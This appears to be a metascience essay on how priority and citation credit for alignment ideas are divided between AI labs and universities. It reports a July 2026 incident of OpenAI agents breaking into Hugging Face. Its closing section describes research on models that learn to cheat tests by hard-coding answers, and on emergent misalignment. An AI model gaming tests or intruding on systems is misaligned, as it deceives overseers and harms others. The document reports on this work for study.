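Under a separate ACL rule, authors should cite the reviewed version of a preprint, when one exists, either alongside the preprint or instead of it. If they cite only the reviewed version, an idea from a 2023 preprint may appear in the citation data as a 2024 work.

arXiv changed its own practice on 31 October 2025. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, which quotes arXiv's complaint that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". Authors now have to show proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will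 probably reject papers without it. The rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers. 404 Media had to correct an article that suggested it did. The rule was still in force in July 2026.

This matters more for alignment than for most of computer science because many alignment ideas start as arguments or research agendas. A paper like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might count as a position paper today. If a university group finishes a position paper in November and a conference accepts it in May, its arXiv date is six months late, while a lab can put a similar paper on its own website the day it is finished. Some universities have an alternative, such as Stanford Libraries, which offers Stanford authors immediate publication in its repository, with a permanent identifier, for papers that arXiv now turns away, and anyone can post on a forum. For position papers since October 2025, a search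 limited to arXiv will often find the wrong date, and the error will be largest for groups with nowhere else to post.

### What a short lead can show

If the dates are sound, a lead of a few days or weeks settles priority, but it is weak evidence for or against transmission. The lead has to be compared with how long the work would take. If the second paper appeared three weeks after the first and its experiments took three months, its authors had been working for more than two months before they could have read the first. They may still have borrowed a phrase or a framing at the end, or heard about the work privately at the beginning. A short theoretical post can be written in a weekend, so three weeks is plenty of time to borrow the whole idea. In a similar spirit, ACL's guidance excuses authors from detailed comparisons with papers that appeared less than three months before the deadline.

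The best evidence on near-simultaneous discoveries comes from structural biology. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used dates from the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team confidentially deposited its model of a protein and when the model became public, usually two to six months later. They counted a race when two teams had deposited models of the same or a very similar protein before either became public. The team whose model came out second was "scooped", but it had finished its model without seeing the winner's. Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 projects, just under 5% of the total.

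In one race between two teams, which team appears to have been first depends on the date used. A team at Leiden University collected its data on 3 February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine deposited its model on 27 March 2013. Leiden deposited its own a week later, eleven weeks before Irvine's became public on 19 June. Leiden's became public on 21 August. Someone with only the public dates might suspect Leiden of borrowing, because Irvine's model came out nine weeks earlier and the Leiden paper discusses Irvine's result.

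Coming second did moderate harm to a project. Scooped projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published than winners, which were published 88% of the time, and about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations over five years, which left the losing paper with about 44% of the pair's total. The journal in which each paper appeared explains most of the citation gap. Among pairs in which both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16% fewer citations, and the difference fell to 4% once Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal.

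The winners weren't quite a random selection, since 28% of winning projects and 22% of losing ones came from top-50 universities, but adjusting for differences like this barely changed the estimates. Reputation had a clearer effect on how the credit was split. When a team with a high reputation beat a little-known one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but when the little-known team won, it received only 46%, so the famous team was cited more even when it came second. If alignment works the same way, a well-known lab or university could easily receive most of the citations for an idea that a smaller group published first.

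These effects may differ in size in alignment research. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it may add less than a second alignment paper with different experiments. Most structural biologists also rarely or never post preprints. Hill and Stein excluded races with a gap of less than two weeks because the order was too uncertain, but disputes in alignment can depend on gaps that short.

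In their data, a third of the scooped papers cited the winner. The share was under 14% when the gap was less than a month and 64% when it was more than eight months. All these teams had finished their models before the winner's became public, so the citations don't show that they took the result from the winner. A missing citation between two papers a few weeks apart also doesn't suggest that anyone was hiding an influence, since most of the scooped teams in that position didn't cite the winner.

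In alignment research, conference submission dates can partly substitute for deposit dates. If two groups submitted papers for the same deadline and neither paper was public yet, each group had the idea before it could read the other's paper. OpenReview may have the submission dates, although many conferences never release rejected papers.

Several versions of Hill and Stein's study share the same title. In the draft of 22 June 2020, they estimate that scooped teams are 2.5 percent less likely to publish (Hill and Stein 2020). In the draft of 12 October 2023, the estimate is 2.6 percent (Hill and Stein 2023). The final paper appeared online on 7 January 2025 and in the journal's March issue. The study's design goes back to at least 2020, but dating the 2.6 percent figure to 2020 would be a small error.

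### A record that someone else can check

A dating record should contain enough for a second person to repeat the work. For the invented case with the three versions, it could look like this:

| | Lab's web article | University's preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A second copy of a model, given the answer but not the reasoning, catches errors that the first copy defends | The same |
| Earliest passage | Third paragraph under "Method" | Section 4, second paragraph |
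| Version | Text as first archived | Version 3; in versions 1 and 2 the second copy sees the reasoning |
| Timestamp | 20 May, as displayed on the page | 2 September, arXiv date stamp |
| Archive copy | 22 May; a copy of the lab's research page from 17 May doesn't list the article | Saved PDFs of all three versions |
| Confidence | High that it was public by 22 May, moderate for 20 May | High for the version, moderate for the day it became public |

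The record should also list the places searched, the names tried for the idea and the date of the search. Researchers should be less confident that the lab's article was the first statement than they are of its date, because an earlier forum post may still turn up. A second person should start with the claim and the documents, and find the relevant passages before looking at the first person's answer. The two will probably agree on the dates, and are more likely to disagree over whether version 1 already contained the idea.

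## Estimating how many citations are missing

A citation is missing when a paper drew on earlier work that doesn't appear in its reference list or in the database. Missing citations lower the counts, but they distort a comparison between labs and universities only when one group is missing a larger share than the other.

### Two sides that borrow equally

Suppose universities take 100 ideas from labs, and labs take 100 from universities. University authors cite the source 80 times and lab authors 40 times. The recording rate, the share of real borrowings that appear as references in the data, is then 80% for universities and 40% for labs. Counting only references between the two sides gives 80 to labs and 40 to universities, so labs appear to have supplied twice as many ideas as universities, even though each supplied 100.

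Now add the references that stay within each side, 300 among universities and 100 among labs.

| Citations received | Universities | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| From their own side | 300 | 100 |
| From the other side | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 340 | 180 |

Universities lead in total citations by almost two to one. Authors make their own side look more important by citing it, and give credit away when they cite the other side. If university authors recorded all 100 of their borrowings from labs, the labs' lead in cross-citations would grow to 2.5 to one. If lab authors added 200 references to each other's papers, labs would overtake universities in total citations, by 380 to 340, even though no one had borrowed more from them. The same would happen if the two sides were swapped.

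The correction is simple if the rates are known:

borrowings = references × q ÷ r

Here r is the recording rate and q is the share of references that acknowledge a real debt, which is 1 in the example. Dividing 80 by 0.8 and 40 by 0.4 gives 100 debts in each direction. Without the rates, we can conclude only that labs were the larger source if the universities' recording rate was less than twice the labs'. The hardest part is estimating q and r, and almost all the evidence on them comes from outside alignment.

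### Why a reference is absent

Authors may not have known the work. In that case it didn't influence them, unless the idea reached them second-hand through a talk or a colleague. Researchers often miss relevant work, and what they miss isn't random. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), which reviews how researchers search and read, notes that they can't read everything relevant and often use the status of a paper or its author as a guide to quality. Citation counts are part of that status, so an early paper from a small group can stay unread even among specialists.

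Authors may also know a work and leave it out because they are short of space, forget it, or would rather not draw attention to it. Readers can't distinguish this from not knowing the work by looking at the reference list alone. Sometimes an earlier draft cites the work, or a public review on OpenReview shows that a referee pointed it out and the authors still didn't add it.

Conference rules on contemporaneous work excuse some omissions, but fewer than people tend to assume. For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS treated papers that appeared online after 1 March, about two and a half months before the deadline, as contemporaneous. Reviewers were not to reject a submission over a comparison with such a paper, but NeurIPS still expected authors to cite and discuss it. Any paper that had influenced the submission counted as prior work, whatever its date. ICLR was more lenient in its 2025 reviewer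 guide. It excused authors from comparing their work with papers published in roughly the last few months, and accepted that they might not know of papers available only on arXiv. Under that rule, failing to cite an influential preprint could remain excusable for years if the preprint never went through peer review. These windows change, so the relevant rule is the one in force at the submission deadline.

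Finally, a paper may cite the work properly but the citation may be lost from the database. This happens mostly with web pages, which matter a lot in alignment. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 111 million references in four large archives, gives a rough idea of the scale. Its first search, of records from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, matched 95.1% of the references. Removing those that were probably not academic works cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%, so perhaps one reference in forty was to something like a news story, a report or a web page. The share is surely higher in alignment, where researchers argue on forums and read lab websites.

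| Reason for the gap | Is there a debt? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Authors didn't know the work | Only if the idea came second-hand | Talks, shared colleagues, the works they do cite |
| Authors left it out | Possibly | Drafts, slides, public reviews |
| Authors thought it common knowledge | Usually | The idea's name in the text, without a reference |
| Authors relied on a rule about contemporaneous work | Not if they had the idea before seeing the other paper | Submission dates, later versions |
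| Database dropped a web page | Possibly, and the authors did cite it | The reference list in the paper itself |

The last gap is the easiest to close, because a program can extract the web addresses from the papers' reference lists. Closing it should come before estimating what authors left out.

### Common knowledge

Once an idea is widely known, people stop citing its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, tried to measure this across whole fields. They define a hidden citation as a clear mention of a discovery without a reference to any of the papers that introduced it.

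To find these automatically, they needed to know which phrases stand for which papers. They took about a million arXiv papers from up to January 2019 and paired each cited paper with the phrases around its citations. They then sorted these pairs into topics with a statistical model called latent Dirichlet allocation. A phrase counts as a topic's catchphrase if it belongs to that topic more than 95% of the time. A paper counts as foundational if it accounts for more than 5% of the topic's pairs.

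One of their examples is the physics term "quantum discord". The model assigned 1,916 of its 1,919 occurrences to a single topic, so the phrase passed easily. A paper from 2001 accounted for 2,091 of that topic's 9,742 pairs, or 21.5%, which made it a foundational paper. Any paper that mentions quantum discord and cites none of the topic's foundational papers adds one hidden citation. When specialists checked topics in two areas of physics, the algorithm had identified nine out of ten of the foundational papers they would have chosen.

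Meng and colleagues found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. In the four they show in detail, hidden citations made up between 34.6% and 65.8% of all the credit they could detect. Foundational papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for each explicit one, a recording rate of about 50%. Meng and colleagues call the figures for individual papers provisional, because the method counts hidden citations by topic and then has to divide them among the topic's papers. The rate also varies widely. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for each explicit one, a recording rate of about 10%, but they estimate that a typical topic with 5,000 citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones, a rate of over 80%. The 50% average is therefore not a reliable estimate for any particular alignment paper.

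The chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cites its source falls by about 20% over 20 years. It is also much lower for frequently mentioned topics, with a correlation of −0.611. Some of that correlation may arise because the number of mentions is also the denominator of the citation rate, but it makes sense that authors feel less need to cite sources for widely discussed topics.

For three of the four topics, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited the foundational paper. Much of the credit goes instead to reviews, textbooks and later applications of the idea. Following references back two steps, as main path analysis does, would recover many of the links that a direct count misses.

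The study also found hidden citations in computer science, for both old topics and new ones such as deep reinforcement learning. The main text describes 818,311 full-text computer science papers, but the supplement shows that this figure includes the papers they cite. The method needs the text of the citing papers, of which there were 120,072. That is still a large sample, but nearly all of today's alignment literature was published after January 2019. Meng and colleagues found hidden citations at institutions of every level of prestige, but didn't compare companies with universities.

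A more basic limit for tracing origins is that the method learns which papers are foundational from the references that authors already give. If a field has settled on the wrong source, the model will learn to treat that source as foundational and credit it with the hidden citations too. The method can show that a recognised paper gets too little credit, but it can't find a paper that the field has forgotten.

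### References to papers that don't exist

The opposite error is citing a paper that did not influence the work, and since 2023 some references have been to papers that do not exist. Language models sometimes invent plausible titles, and authors paste them in without checking. Zhao and colleagues looked for these invented references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (a server for social science and law) and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

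A cited title can fail to match any record because it is misspelled, because the database has gaps, or because the reference is invented. After Zhao and colleagues cleaned up the titles and searched again, 1.54% of references still had no match, and a Google Scholar search accounted for some of those. The remaining share had been fairly stable until late 2022, before language models were in wide use. They treated that earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as invented, so they can estimate how many references are invented but can't identify which ones.

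By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That came to roughly 12,700 invented references that month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 for 2025. They consider this a lower bound because they looked only for titles that don't exist. They estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In a set of bioRxiv preprints that later became journal articles, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version.

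For tracing ideas across labs and universities, invented references are a much smaller problem than missing citations. At arXiv's rate, 10,000 references would include about 39 invented ones, and most of those would drop out of a citation network because they match no paper in it. The rate is higher in computer science than in most fields, but probably not by enough to make invented references the larger problem.

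When an invented reference names a real researcher, that person has on average 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also lean towards prominent researchers, although Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If language models now help to choose what people cite, they may be sending real citations to labs and universities that are already famous. This effect may matter more than the number of invented references, which doesn't measure it.

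### Do references reflect influence?

Even a genuine citation may not mean that the cited paper influenced the work. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) asked researchers why they cite other people's work. About 32% thought it important to please a journal by citing papers from it, and 26% cited people to stay on good terms with them. About 11% copied references from another paper's list, which the study describes as citing work they had never read. These figures are rough because the percentages imply a sample of about 198 people, and respondents probably under-report such habits.

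Teplitskiy and colleagues asked about particular references, which is a better test. Their study appeared as a preprint, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), and in a journal in 2022. Each author rated how much two references from one of their own papers had influenced their research choices. The five-step scale ran from a reference without which the paper would have been very similar to one that had motivated the entire project. The study collected ratings of 17,154 references from 9,380 authors, who reported that 54% had had little or no influence.

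So q may be near one half for academic papers in general. If it were the same in both directions, it would cancel out of any comparison between labs and universities. But the survey also found that references to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect real influence. Suppose half of the references to lab papers reflect real influence but only two fifths of those to university papers do, because the lab papers are better known. Of 100 references in each direction, 50 would then reflect real influence from labs and 40 from universities. Authors might also exaggerate the influence of famous papers, since it is more respectable to have learned from a classic. In a second part of the survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some authors, but not others, how often a paper had been cited. Seeing a low count made authors think less of the paper.

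Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000) surveyed inventors about earlier patents that their own patents cited and, as a control, a similar patent that they hadn't cited. Inventors were more likely to have learned from the cited patents than from the control, but perhaps half of the citations reflected neither apparent communication nor a technical connection that the inventors could see. Patent examiners add some citations themselves, so the share of such citations in research papers could well be different.

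All these surveys start from existing references, so they give us information about q but very little about r. To estimate r, researchers have to start from the influence and then check whether a reference followed. Roach and Cohen (2013), in *Lens or Prism?*, did this for patents by matching companies' patents with a survey in which the companies' research and development labs reported how they used public research, meaning work from universities and government institutes. Citations reflected what the companies took from published work reasonably well. They tended to miss what came through private contacts and contracts, and what fed into the companies' own basic research, so counting patent citations can seriously understate how much companies draw on public research. References to scientific papers were a better guide than references to other patents.

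Alignment has many private channels of this kind, such as mentoring and internships, so lab papers could well leave out some of the university work they draw on in the same way. But university researchers who hear about a result from a friend at a lab may leave it out just as often. The survey asked only companies, so Roach and Cohen's data can't show which side cites a smaller share of the work it uses.

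### Idea twins

Comparing lab papers directly with university papers is unfair if they contain different ideas. Bikard's twins, pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, avoid this problem. When one twin comes from a company and the other from a university, both report the same discovery, so researchers can see which version people cite.

In *Made in Academia*, Bikard (2018) started with 42,106 research articles published in 15 leading journals from 2000 to 2010. He looked for pairs of works that these articles cited together at least once. Each work needed at least five citations in the set, and the two could not share an author or be published more than a calendar year apart. That left 449,417 pairs.

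For each pair of papers, he then divided the number of articles citing both by the number citing either, and kept the 2,320 pairs for which the result was above 50%. He checked the text of the citing articles and kept the 720 pairs whose two papers were always cited next to each other. In 49 of these pairs, one paper came from a company and the other from academia. Some papers belonged to more than one pair, so he grouped the 49 pairs into 39 discoveries, covering 90 papers.

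The twins seem to be close matches. They came out 2.2 months apart on average, and in 24 of the 39 cases the papers appeared back to back in a journal. Bikard also had postdoctoral researchers compare the papers without knowing who wrote them. The academic papers were more detailed, but he found no significant difference in clarity, sophistication or practical emphasis.

Bikard then looked at 479 patents that cited at least one of the twins, leaving out inventors who worked at the same organisation as any of the authors. Inventors can cite either paper or both, and US patent rules don't require a second reference that adds nothing. When inventors cited only one, they were twice as likely to choose the company's paper. Overall, they were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper.

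The inventors cited both papers in 43% of cases. If the other 57% split two to one in favor of the company's paper, that paper is cited in about 81% of cases and the academic one in about 62%, which is about 23% less. The gap remained when Bikard excluded inventors who had ever written a paper with anyone who worked on the twin papers. It also appeared for academics from the most prestigious universities. In interviews, several people in industry said they trusted results from companies more because they expected academic findings to be harder to reproduce.

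Bikard's study is the closest thing to a direct comparison of recording rates, because the twin papers report the same discovery and only its origin differs. But it covers patents, mostly in the life sciences. Every patent in the data cites at least one twin, so the study can't show how many inventors used a discovery and cited neither paper. Bikard suspects that scientists may have the opposite bias and pay more attention to papers from academia, but his data couldn't test this.

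Later studies used the same design for other questions. Bikard and Marx (2019), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, used 147 simultaneous discoveries to check that companies pay more attention to academic work from places with a lot of related industry. *Standing on the Shoulders of (Male) Giants* reports that papers by women received 37% fewer citations in patents than papers by men with the same idea. Paired papers from a lab and a university may also differ in location and in their authors' gender, so a study of alignment would have to separate these effects.

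Bikard chose his twins by how scientific papers cite them, then measured how patents cite them. There are few alignment patents, so such a study would probably have to use papers for both steps. It would then select pairs that papers already cite together and measure whether papers cite them equally, which would guarantee a small gap. Pairs in which everyone cites only the lab's paper, or only the university's, would never enter the sample. It would be better to have readers pick the twins from their content and dates, without seeing the citation counts.

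### Estimating a recording rate

To estimate r directly, a researcher needs a list of borrowings compiled from sources other than reference lists, such as interviews, acknowledgments, workshop records and code comments. The researcher then checks how many of these borrowings also appear as references.

If interviews identify 50 cases in which a lab took an idea from a university, and the lab's papers cite the source in 20 of them, the recording rate is 40%, with a 95% range of about 28% to 54%. If the labs' papers contain 40 genuine references to universities, the number of borrowings is then somewhere between 75 and 145. If another 50 interviews identify cases in which a university took an idea from a lab, and 40 of those are cited, the universities' rate is 80%, with a range of 67% to 89%. These are the rates in the opening example, but the universities' rate could still be anywhere from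 1.4 to 2.9 times the labs'. Labs are the larger source if the true ratio is below two, and universities are if it is above two, so even a hundred interviews would not settle the question.

Interview-based estimates of the share of influences that researchers cite are likely to be too high, because the people who readily acknowledge an influence in an interview are probably the ones who cited it. It helps to also interview the researchers who influenced them, though these researchers tend to overestimate their own influence.

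Without the interviews, a researcher can still report how large a difference in how often authors cite the university and lab work they draw on would reverse the result. In the invented table of 10,000 references used to explain citation preference, universities cited labs 1,500 times and labs cited universities 1,200 times, so labs look like the larger source. But if authors are 23% less likely to cite an idea they took from a university than one they took from a lab, as inventors were in Bikard's patents, the 1,200 references to universities represent as much borrowing as 1,560 references to labs would, which makes universities the slightly larger source. A lead of 25% in cross-citations is therefore too small to be strong evidence of who learned from whom.

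### Learning from human preferences

The best-known technique in alignment shows how credit can move without anyone behaving badly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people choose the better of two short video clips of a system playing a game or controlling a simulated robot. A second model learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward for training the system. The researchers worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind. The approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way to train chatbots.

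The 2017 paper credits its predecessors generously, listing about ten earlier works on learning from human ratings or rankings, most of them from universities and public institutes. It states that its algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues in France, from 2012 and 2014. Its way of asking people for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University. The 2017 paper added scale, using deep neural networks on much harder problems than the French group's, which were small and relied on hand-chosen features of the task.

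Five years later, the InstructGPT paper described RLHF as "originally developed" for simulated robots and Atari games, citing the 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up, both from the labs. University papers do much the same. In 2023, a Stanford group published a paper on direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to RLHF. The paper's introduction cites Christiano and colleagues and Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* for the existing method, though a later section mentions older academic work on learning from preferences.

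A count of the work that recent papers cite for RLHF will therefore favor the labs, which is correct as a measure of prominence. University researchers developed the basic approach about five years earlier, though they were not the first to make it work with deep networks. It is unusually clear how the ideas reached the labs, because the lab researchers recorded whose work they had followed.

It's debatable whether the recent papers have a citation missing. If they took the method from the 2017 paper, that is the one they should cite, and readers can find the earlier work in its related-work section. The automatic method of Meng and colleagues wouldn't help, since a model trained on these references would almost certainly link "RLHF" to the 2017 paper and assign the hidden citations to it too. Reading the 2017 paper's reference list takes about ten minutes and shows that the basic approach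 originated at several universities rather than at two companies.

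## Estimating the effect of delayed and unpublished lab work

Publication lag is the time between having a result and making it public. For any paper,

public date = date of the result + publication lag

Publication records contain only the date a result became public. That date is enough to establish priority if credit goes to the first to publish. Establishing who had the result first also requires subtracting the lag between obtaining and publishing it, which authors rarely report. Some results are never published and so have no public date. If labs and universities differ in how long they wait to publish or how much work they leave unpublished, publication dates will be biased toward the side that publishes sooner or publishes more of its work.

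### What is known about lab publication

The broadest recent count covers AI start-ups in general. In July 2026, the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and his colleagues posted a preprint about all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. According to a Chinese news article on the study, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (Xu, 2026), they found 2,077 journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. Of these, 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none of these publications. In 2025, the companies produced about one in every thousand AI papers.

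The top 5% of the companies (about 16) received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers.

These figures are weak evidence about alignment. Most of the 317 companies presumably do no alignment research, and many may have nothing to publish. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, so it shouldn't be among the 317. The study also didn't count web posts. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told Xu's readers to expect this gap, because start-ups often prefer blog posts and technical reports to journals, where peer review can take months or years. He thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check the work.

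The study also has no count of all results, published and unpublished, so it can't show what share was withheld. A company with no papers may have withheld fifty results or had none to withhold. Any count of published work has this problem, including the one by Strauss and colleagues.

Evidence about individual labs comes mostly from journalists. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to vet its research papers more strictly before release. Stricter vetting could delay publication further, increase the share of results that are never published, or both. Stanford University (2025) reported that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, down markedly from the year before. But the index scores companies on what they disclose about matters such as training data, not on whether they let researchers publish papers.

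In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described negotiations over what outside evaluators may publish about the models they test. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Some evaluators already have contracts with labs that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

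Both companies gave a milder account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of a report but normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

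Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarises further detail that Anthropic published on 15 October. Only evaluators on the lowest of three access levels need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic may require those on the upper two to make narrow redactions, which they can dispute in public. Six METR employees have the highest level, which covers internal systems but not customer data or the model's architecture.

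These terms cover evaluators' reports, so they affect how to read a non-profit's publications but don't show how long a lab holds back its own research. If METR reports a finding in June, a lab's review may account for part of the delay, and the report may omit an idea that METR saw inside the lab. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but conceded that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

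### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

The most obvious reason for a lab to withhold research is to protect trade secrets. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points out in Xu's article that drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cites as a warning Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models, because Google patented parts of the design but nobody paid Google for it.

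Security is another reason for delay, since a lab that finds a way around its own model's safeguards has good cause to fix the model before describing the attack. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that secret research, like open publication, could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

Results can also go unpublished without anyone deciding to keep them secret, because writing them up takes time. A training trick that works may need weeks of extra experiments before a conference would accept a paper on it, and the people who could run them may already be busy with the next model.

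Labs also have reasons to publish early. A paper brings publicity, and researchers who want a public record of their work may prefer an employer that lets them publish. A lab can also give a project more people and computing power than most university groups can. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, puts 2025 spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on building AI tools at $380 billion, and mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. Money on this scale can shorten both the research and the writing up, so a lab could have an idea later than a university and still get the result first.

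University researchers delay and abandon work too. They may hold a paper until a conference deadline, or leave a thesis chapter unpublished when the student who wrote it takes a job. In the protein races that Hill and Stein studied, even the winning teams, many of them at universities, published only 88% of their projects. No comparable figure seems to exist for alignment research at either labs or universities. Researchers therefore have to measure which of the two is slower, and by how much, before they correct for the difference.

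### The lag model

Suppose a lab gets a result on 1 January and a university independently gets the same result on 1 March. The lab's publication lag averages 8 months, with a standard deviation of 4, and the university's averages 3 months, with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the university's paper will appear at the beginning of June and the lab's at the beginning of September.

If both lags follow a normal distribution and neither affects the other, the chance that the lab's paper comes out first is

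P = Φ((d + μᵤ − μₗ) / √(σₗ² + σᵤ²))

Here d is the lab's lead in months, μₗ and μᵤ are the average lags of the lab and the university, and σₗ and σᵤ are the standard deviations of those lags. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The fraction is (2 + 3 − 8) / √20, or −0.67, so P is about 25%. Although the lab was first by two months, the university will publish first about three times out of four.

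If the lab never publishes 40% of its results and the university publishes everything, the lab's paper comes out first in only 15% of cases (0.6 × 25%). Someone who studied pairs of rival papers would still find the lab ahead in 25% of them, because when the lab doesn't publish, only the university's paper exists and people outside the lab don't know that it worked on the same problem.

Changing the publication lags can reverse the bias. In each row below, one side gets the result two months before the other, and both sides publish. A side with an average lag of 8 months has a standard deviation of 4 months, and a side with an average lag of 3 months has a standard deviation of 2 months.

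| First to get the result | Lab's average lag | University's average lag | Chance that the lab publishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 8 months | 3 months | 25% |
| Lab | 3 months | 3 months | 76% |
| Lab | 3 months | 8 months | 94% |
| University | 8 months | 3 months | 6% |
| University | 3 months | 8 months | 75% |

In the last row, which reverses the roles in the first, the university has the result first but the lab publishes first three times out of four. Even when both have the same short lag, chance puts the papers in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

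We can also use the model to infer who had a result first from who published first. Suppose the lab is slower to publish than the university, and that before seeing any papers we think either side is equally likely to have been two months ahead. If the lab's paper comes out first, the chance that the lab had the result first rises from 50% to 81%. If the university's paper comes out first, the chance that the university had the result first rises only to 56%, because its paper could have come out first just through faster publishing.

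The lab needs a five-month lead, the difference between the two average lags, to have an even chance of publishing first. If it also leaves 40% of its results unpublished, it needs a lead of more than nine months. If both the lab and the university leave 40% of their results unpublished and the lab's lead is two months, the lab publishes first, or alone, in 33% of cases, the university does in 51%, and neither publishes in 16%.

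The normal distribution is convenient, but it gives the university's lag a 7% chance of being negative, which would mean announcing a result before having it. A lognormal distribution, which has a long tail and no negative values, gives 23% instead of 25% for the same averages and standard deviations, so the choice hardly matters here.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because a lab that sees a rival's preprint may rush out its own paper the following week. That can't change which paper came first, but it makes the two groups' work look closer in time than it was. If the lab hears about the preprint before it is public, the order can change too.

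### Measuring a lag

To apply the model to a real dispute, researchers need a date for the result. They could use the date of the first experiment that worked, the last experiment in the paper, or the first complete draft. These dates can be months apart, so researchers have to use the same definition for labs and universities. Code histories, experiment logs and dated drafts are the obvious sources, and authors can supply them after publication without revealing much new information.

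Suppose that 30 groups at labs and 30 at universities each look up these dates for one project, and that the average lags are 8 months for labs and 3 months for universities. With the standard deviations used above, the five-month difference has a margin of error of about 1.6 months. The lab's chance of publishing first would then be between 15% and 38%. This range is narrow enough to show that the lab is slower to publish, but not to settle a particular dispute.

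Averaging only published papers will underestimate the publication lag, because the slowest projects aren't out yet. If the true average lag for labs is 8 months and a researcher checks 12 months after a batch of results, about 84% of the papers that will eventually appear are out, and their average lag is just under 7 months. Researchers can correct for this by starting from a list of results instead of a list of papers, and recording each unpublished result as having waited at least the number of months since it was obtained. Labs and universities would have to provide these lists themselves.

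### Inoculation prompting

A language model can learn bad habits from its training examples. If it is trained on programs that pass their tests by hard-coding the expected answers, it learns to cheat in the same way. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the cheating. When tested without the instruction, the model cheats much less than one trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts. This is probably because the instruction already makes the model cheat, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat in general.

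Two teams published the technique in October 2025, in papers whose titles both begin with *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added a statement to the training prompt that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The technique also reduced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) focused on whether the model still learns the useful part of its training, and found that it mostly did across four settings.

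Calling the first paper the university's and the second the lab's is not very accurate. Only two of the second paper's 11 authors, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, were Anthropic staff. According to a post by Wichers and colleagues on Anthropic's website, two more were on the Anthropic Fellows programme, five were at MATS, one was at Redwood Research and one was at Constellation. The paper's statement of contributions credits three of the MATS authors, Christine Ye, Emil Ryd and Neil Rathi, with the proof of concept, and describes the two Anthropic employees as advisers.

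Tan and colleagues worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit, and their affiliations also include University College London, McGill University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. MATS lists their paper too, under its fellow Daniel Tan, and the AI Security Institute also lists it. A count by institution could therefore credit MATS with both papers.

The dates are close together. The Center on Long-Term Risk dates Tan and colleagues' paper to 5 October. A joint announcement on LessWrong, also titled *Inoculation prompting*, introduced both papers as released that day. The announcement was probably up by 9 October, the date of a comment that links to it. Anthropic's own post is dated 16 October.

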